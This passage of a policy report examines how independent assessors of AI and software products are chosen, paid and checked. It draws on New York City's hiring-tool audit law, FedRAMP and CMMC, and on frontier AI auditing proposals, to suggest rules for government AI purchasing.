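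The federation wants private auditors to do the testing partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. A federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence. An administration that controlled accreditation and assignments could steer work toward auditors that shared its views, for instance on what counts as ideological bias in a chatbot. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make this harder.

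| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, by repeating 20% of readings |
| OpenAI's blueprint for federal law | The developer | Not settled | A certification system that doesn't exist yet |
| Common fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | Developers, mainly | Accreditation bodies |
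| Federal clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, through accreditation and oversight |
| Payment by an insurer | The insurer | The insurer, which can pass on the cost in premiums | The insurer, which loses money if the assessment is wrong |
| Payment by the buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, if it has the skills |

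OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how strict outside scrutiny should be, but both would have developers hire their own assessors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) quotes the proposal in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint that large developers "annually retain" an independent auditor. In a framework published days later, Anthropic also proposed that each developer hire its own evaluator, but warned that companies might shop for lenient ones.

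The companies differed more clearly in Massachusetts. In July, OpenAI endorsed a state bill on frontier AI that didn't go as far as the version Anthropic had backed weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The version Anthropic backed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the findings, and it let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Frequent tests and published reports would make it harder to hide a bad result, but a developer could still replace an assessor it found too strict.

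Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. The government would first need access to the models, as well as methods and specialists it now lacks. This is sensible for a handful of developers, but much less so for the thousands of products that agencies, hospitals and schools buy.

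### Who sees the full report

None of these arrangements helps a buyer much if the vendor can edit the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting companies correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. A buyer therefore needs some assurance that the summary is fair.

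The assessor can read the full version of a report and state publicly whether the omissions from the public version are justified. METR has already done so for one developer's safety document. Khan proposes that developers also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes about what they may withhold. Either measure would have made it harder to remove the knife results from Evolv's public report without anyone outside noticing.

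A large buyer can ask for the complete report under a confidentiality agreement before signing. It should also ask who wrote the criteria and whether the vendor commissioned assessments it hasn't disclosed. If a vendor hires three assessors and shows customers only the most favorable report, the customers would be misled even if all three assessors were honest.

### The shortage of qualified assessors

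Random assignment requires a reasonable number of assessors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year of the experiment. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes that assess frontier AI probably employed only a few hundred people in total. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

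The commentary in Fortune is more optimistic. It argues that specialist evaluators, cybersecurity companies and the major audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that what is missing is a system that requires and rewards independent assessment. This is probably truer of ordinary business software than of the most capable models, since the commentary acknowledges that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build those models.

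A shortage of assessors makes independence rules harder to apply. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares they can't sell yet, and that others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period for people who move in either direction. If most of the experts work for developers, a two-year wait would exclude many of the best-qualified assessors. A more practical rule might let former employees assess other companies immediately, but not their old employer or any company in which they own shares.

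A shortage of assessors might also make them more independent, because a vendor can't easily threaten to replace an assessor when nobody else is available. But an assessor that gets most of its income from two or three large developers still can't afford to lose one. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Buyers should therefore ask what share of an assessor's income comes from the vendor, as well as the price of the report.

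### Standards for the profession

Even a buyer willing to choose its own assessor may struggle to identify a good one. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Accreditation is the first thing he would build. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said customers will always suspect an assessor that the vendor pays, so an accreditation body has to check that assessors follow the rules. Both firms would probably benefit if accreditation kept out less established competitors, but customers do need some way to tell assessors apart.

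Fathom also found that the field lacks shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest, and that the law hasn't settled who is liable when an approved system causes harm. Liability could help offset the incentive to please sellers who bring repeat business. In the earlier example, an assessor risked $500,000 of other business by passing a bad product. If a harmed customer could also recover $1 million from the assessor, honesty would be more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeded about 7%, instead of 20%. But unlimited liability could drive small assessors out of a market that already has few, so Brown wants specialized insurance for the profession.

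Several organizations are working on rules for assessors. In December 2025, METR, RAND, Transluce and others formed the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. California's AB 1405 sets independence standards for registered auditors, and the UK government plans a voluntary code of ethics. Rules that assessors write for themselves benefit from their expertise, but an outside body should be able to enforce them.

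The EU is developing a system for scoring the evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may change.

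Independence is a matter of degree, so scoring evaluators could be more useful than passing or failing them. But averaging their scores for independence and expertise could hide a serious conflict of interest. An evaluator that scores 10 out of 10 for expertise and 2 for independence has the same average as one that scores 6 for both. Requiring a minimum score for each would prevent strong technical skills from making up for dependence on the developer.

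Buyers of ordinary products can often use less specialized assessors. Testing the city's benefit software requires experienced caseworkers and someone who knows statistics, but not an expert on biological weapons. The city could write the test criteria itself and draw an assessor by lot from a list of qualified firms that have done no recent business with the bidders. If the work cost $30,000, three finalists could each pay $10,000 into an account that the city controls. That might discourage a small vendor with a one in three chance of winning, so the city could refund the losing bidders and have the winner cover their shares.

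## What happened where independent assessment was made compulsory

Three American mandates show what can happen when outside assessment is compulsory. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. FedRAMP requires a security assessment of the cloud services that federal agencies use, and the Defense Department's CMMC program was meant to do the same for its contractors' own computer systems. Only the New York law requires an assessment of how a system treats people, so it is the closest precedent for AI purchasing.

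### New York City's audit of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits an employer from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These duties fall on the employer, not on the vendor from which it usually rents the tool. The city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere.

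The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women. The rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84, slightly above the traditional warning level of 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and for each combination of race and sex.

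The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can post that result and keep using the tool, although it might lose a discrimination case under other laws. The city relied on publicity, hoping that applicants would avoid employers with bad audits and that employers would then demand fairer tools from vendors.

Auditors also don't have to test for bias by age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

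### Why so few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. In late 2023 the students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of less educated workers.

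These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used a hiring tool at all. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. That is easy to decide, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that treats a résumé-ranking program's score as one of four equal factors would need no audit, even though another employer using the same software could need one. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

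Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and nobody can tell whether the employer has broken the law. The city can't calculate a compliance rate because it doesn't know how many employers should have posted an audit.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the public comments on the city's rules and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Companies wanted to keep the rules limited to tools that "substantially assist" a decision. Advocacy groups warned that this wording would let employers exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

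Employers with bad results also had a financial reason not to post them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. If posting a poor audit raises an employer's chance of paying a $1 million discrimination settlement by two percentage points, the expected cost of posting is $20,000. Not posting is then cheaper unless the chance of a full year's maximum fine is above about 4%. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

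This probably helps explain why the audits that Wright and colleagues found look so good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level.

### What the auditors could check

City rules specify the calculation, but as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes, auditors largely decide how to get access to a tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

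Audits often depended on data held by vendors, which had no legal duty to share it. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers hindered audits, and one described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor. Because the rules said so little about sampling, a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results, as the same auditor admitted. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female, an assumption that makes the audit worthless as a test for sex bias.

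The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as independent. Some auditors advised their clients on how to fix problems, while others thought an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. Some early audits came from another department of the employer.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Six people spent hundreds of hours on the search, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each. Even if only one ratio in 40 is low, many reports of that length will include one.

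Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left those people out of the calculation. If a group has a applicants of whom s advance, and the tool also judged x people whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In the earlier example, 84 of 200 women advanced. If the tool had also judged 100 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could have been anywhere from 28% to 61%. With the men's rate at 50%, the impact ratio could have been anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that placing all the unknown applicants in one group is an extreme assumption. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of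 groups as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, which is still enough to undermine a reassuring report.

About one report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. But some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so they measured the fairness of their own software rather than the tool's. Employers can also pool their records with those of other customers of the same vendor. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from HireVue, a video-interview company, appeared to share some results. Sharing is cheaper, but an applicant can't tell how much of the data came from the employer.

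Companies still advertised the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases," although its public report didn't show how many applicants were in each group. Another company's auditor said that tools had "passed" even though the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Critics had predicted this kind of false assurance, and these cases are the best evidence that a mandate can produce it.

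### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited for complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department had received few. She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

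Few complaints were to be expected, because applicants rarely know that an employer has used a tool to assess them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. When they did complain, the city often lost the complaint. The New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, had staff make test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

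The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement system "ineffective." The department had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while state auditors who reviewed the same set found at least 17 potential ones. City staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. The 17 are not proven violations, and one company may account for several of them, but the gap is large enough to suggest that city staff were looking for the wrong things or barely looking.

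Better rechecking would not have been expensive. In Gujarat it took equipment and factory visits, but in New York it would have taken only a careful reading of 32 reports.

The city has since promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Its regulator is also more forceful. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. More enforcement should help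 against employers that the law plainly covers, but not much against those that have legally arranged to fall outside it.

### Whether hiring became fairer

Nobody knows whether the audited tools became fairer. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Few reports identified the version of the tool. A change in the impact ratio from one year to the next could therefore reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

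The law did change some behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had given up the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used them for all jobs except those in New York. Dropping the tools protects applicants only if the people who replace the software are less biased, and no law requires those people to be audited. Some auditors saw a more modest benefit, in that clients had to write down what their systems did, sometimes for the first time, and nontechnical employees began to ask questions about them.

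Illinois has since tried a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An Illinois employer can't comply just by publishing evidence that its tool discriminates. But a worker or the state still has to discover the discrimination, which may be difficult without an audit.

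### FedRAMP's shared security assessments

FedRAMP, which the US government created in 2011, addresses one of the main objections to compulsory assessment, the cost of repeating it. Each agency used to vet cloud services separately. Under FedRAMP, the vendor hires an approved assessor to check its service against federal security standards, and FedRAMP's staff review the result. Other agencies can then rely on the same assessment, and a 2022 law requires them to presume that it is adequate.

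This saves agencies work, but the vendor's costs are hard to predict. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

Agencies that share a review also share its mistakes. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, 20 agencies that rely on a single review have a 30% chance of all missing it. With 20 separate and equally good reviews, six agencies would miss it on average, but the other 14 could warn them. A shared assessment therefore needs to be better than the ones it replaces, and the body that approves it has to be willing to reject it.

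A ProPublica investigation describes FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email, but they never got the detail they wanted even for that. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

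A new director reopened the case in 2024 with a different team. The team reviewed only two of the many services in GCC High, found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for and repaired vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a warning that it carried unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product.

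Those agencies had been free to adopt GCC High during the review. By the time FedRAMP had to decide, much of Washington depended on it, and the Justice Department was pressing for approval. A buyer that installs a product before the assessment is finished will likewise have to decide on a product it already depends on.

The assessors had also had doubts. Microsoft had hired first Coalfire and then Kratos, and a former FedRAMP reviewer said that both firms privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence if they were unwilling to put them in a report for a paying client. This probably revealed problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but agencies that read only the official report wouldn't have learned of them. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

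Microsoft says that it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that Microsoft has since met the conditions of the authorization. ProPublica relied on internal records and on interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors, some of them anonymous. Microsoft may be right about the diagrams, but that doesn't explain why FedRAMP approved a product that its own reviewers said they couldn't assess.

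FedRAMP's scrutiny was finding real faults, so the case doesn't show that the program is useless. One reviewer told the Justice Department that each time the team had managed to see inside part of the system, it had "uncovered an issue." FedRAMP also says that Amazon and Google routinely provided the kind of diagrams that Microsoft didn't. Hackers have broken into at least one service that FedRAMP had authorized, though a break-in doesn't prove that the assessment was bad. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service. To know whether the program improves security, researchers would have to compare break-ins at similar services with and without an assessment, and account for attackers' preference for government targets.

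Recent reforms have emphasized speed. In March 2025, the government launched FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the documentation with automated checks and lets vendors apply without first finding an agency to sponsor them. Automated checks can run every day, so they should catch changes that a yearly review would miss. But the program now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while approving services at a record rate. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the program's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to determine whether a service "is secure enough." This returns the judgment to agencies, many of which lack the staff to make it and were supposed to benefit most from the shared review.

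### CMMC and the supply of assessors

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification because self-attestation had failed. Defense contractors that handled sensitive information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but they could judge their own compliance. In 2019, the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements.

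CMMC has three levels. Companies at the lowest level assess themselves every year against a short list of basic safeguards. The middle level covers the 110 requirements, and most contracts at that level were to require certification by an accredited outside firm every three years. A government team assesses the few companies at the top level.

At the middle level, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet. With at least 88 points, it can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix the gaps, but only if nearly all of them are one-point items. A company that lacks only multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) would score 105 and still fail. This is much better than the scoring of Evolv's weapons scanners, where high marks for minor features made up for failing to detect knives.

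The Defense Department estimates that certifying a small company costs about $105,000 over three years, including the company's own preparation. Assessing itself against the same 110 requirements would cost the company about $37,000, so the outside assessment adds about $68,000, or $23,000 a year. Small vendors who complain about the total don't separate out this added cost. Neither estimate includes the cost of meeting the requirements, because contractors already had to meet them.

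The department expected about 77,000 companies to need outside certification eventually, which would mean nearly 26,000 assessments a year. If 100 accredited firms shared them equally, each would have to finish about one every working day. Assessors can't certify companies they helped to prepare, so demand for advice also takes experts away from assessment.

The department planned to introduce the requirement in phases to give the market time to grow. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, was to make outside certification a routine condition of contracts, but the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, suspended it in July 2026. Contractors that had paid for certification early had taken on an expense that their slower competitors avoided. More companies may now wait to see whether a regulator's start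 date holds before they prepare for it. European companies may have learned the same thing from the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The suspension also means that CMMC can't yet show whether compulsory outside certification reduces break-ins.

### The three mandates compared

| | Local Law 144 | FedRAMP | CMMC, middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the assessment | The employer using the tool | The cloud vendor | The contractor |
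| Who decides whether the rule applies | Mostly the employer | The government, when it buys | The government, in the contract |
| What the assessor examines | Selection rates by race and sex | Security controls and documents | 110 security requirements |
| Pass mark | None | Federal standards, with room for judgment | 110 points, or 88 with minor gaps to fix |
| Who hires the assessor | The employer | The vendor | The contractor |
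| Penalty for going without | Up to $1,500 a day; no known enforcement by mid-2025 | No authorization, though agencies used GCC High while it was under review | Loss of the contract, once the requirement applies |
| Assessor supply | 11 auditors behind the published reports | Approved firms, with a backlog at FedRAMP itself | Accredited firms; the requirement is suspended |
| Evidence of better outcomes | None; too little data to judge | Reviewers found real faults, but no comparison exists | Too early |

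In all three cases, the organization being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. But the New York law would have failed even with fully independent auditors, because most employers never had to hire an auditor and those with bad results could keep using the tool.

### What carries over to AI

A law on government AI purchases could more easily avoid New York's problem with scope. The city doesn't know which tools private employers use, but a government has records of its own contracts. The law could require each agency to list every AI system it buys and, for each one, publish either an assessment or a signed explanation of why the system is exempt. Anyone could then count the missing assessments and challenge a doubtful exemption. The law would still miss free tools and software bought on a purchasing card unless agencies had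 to list those too.

The scoring system in CMMC is harder to copy. An assessor can check whether a company encrypts its laptops, and the answer will usually be the same the next day. Nobody can write a similar list of everything benefit software must get right, because each of the city's 200,000 applications is different and the software may handle similar applications differently. Even a security requirement can leave room for argument about what counts as proof, as the dispute over Microsoft's diagrams shows.

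An assessor can use a checklist for some parts of an AI purchase, such as whether the vendor records the model version, gives notice of changes, keeps logs, and lets a caseworker overrule the software. Requirements like these are easy to verify and worth having. But a law might contain nothing else, and a vendor could then meet every requirement and still sell software that wrongly rejects a fifth of eligible families.

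To regulate how a system behaves, the law has to specify a test instead of a feature. New York specified the statistic but left out the other things that make a test meaningful: which cases to use, how to treat missing data, how large the sample must be, and what result is unacceptable. Suppose the city requires its benefit software to be at least 90% accurate and tests it on 300 randomly chosen applications. Getting 270 right would meet the target exactly, but the true accuracy could still be 87%. To put the whole 95% confidence interval above 90%, the software would have to get about 279 right. If the rule specifies only 90% accuracy, the vendor and the assessor can choose either passing score, and they will probably choose 270.

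A legislature could have a public body set pass marks for common high-risk uses of AI, such as welfare decisions, because it can't write one mark for all AI. For other uses, it could have agencies set and publish their own marks before they see any bids. That is slower than requiring an "independent audit" and leaving the details to the market, as New York did. But New York's experience suggests that employers, vendors and auditors will settle those details in their own favor if the law doesn't.

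Agencies could share a file like FedRAMP's for AI products too, although each would still have to test accuracy on its own cases. They should not be able to put a product into full use until the shared review is finished. A small pilot with an end date would let them learn about the product without making it impractical to reject.

Phasing in a requirement, as CMMC did, could also fill the largest gap in the evidence, which is whether these mandates work. None of the three came with a plan for finding out. If a state had enough assessors for only half of its agencies in the first year, it could choose that half by lottery and compare the two groups' error rates, complaints and successful appeals before extending the rule to the rest.
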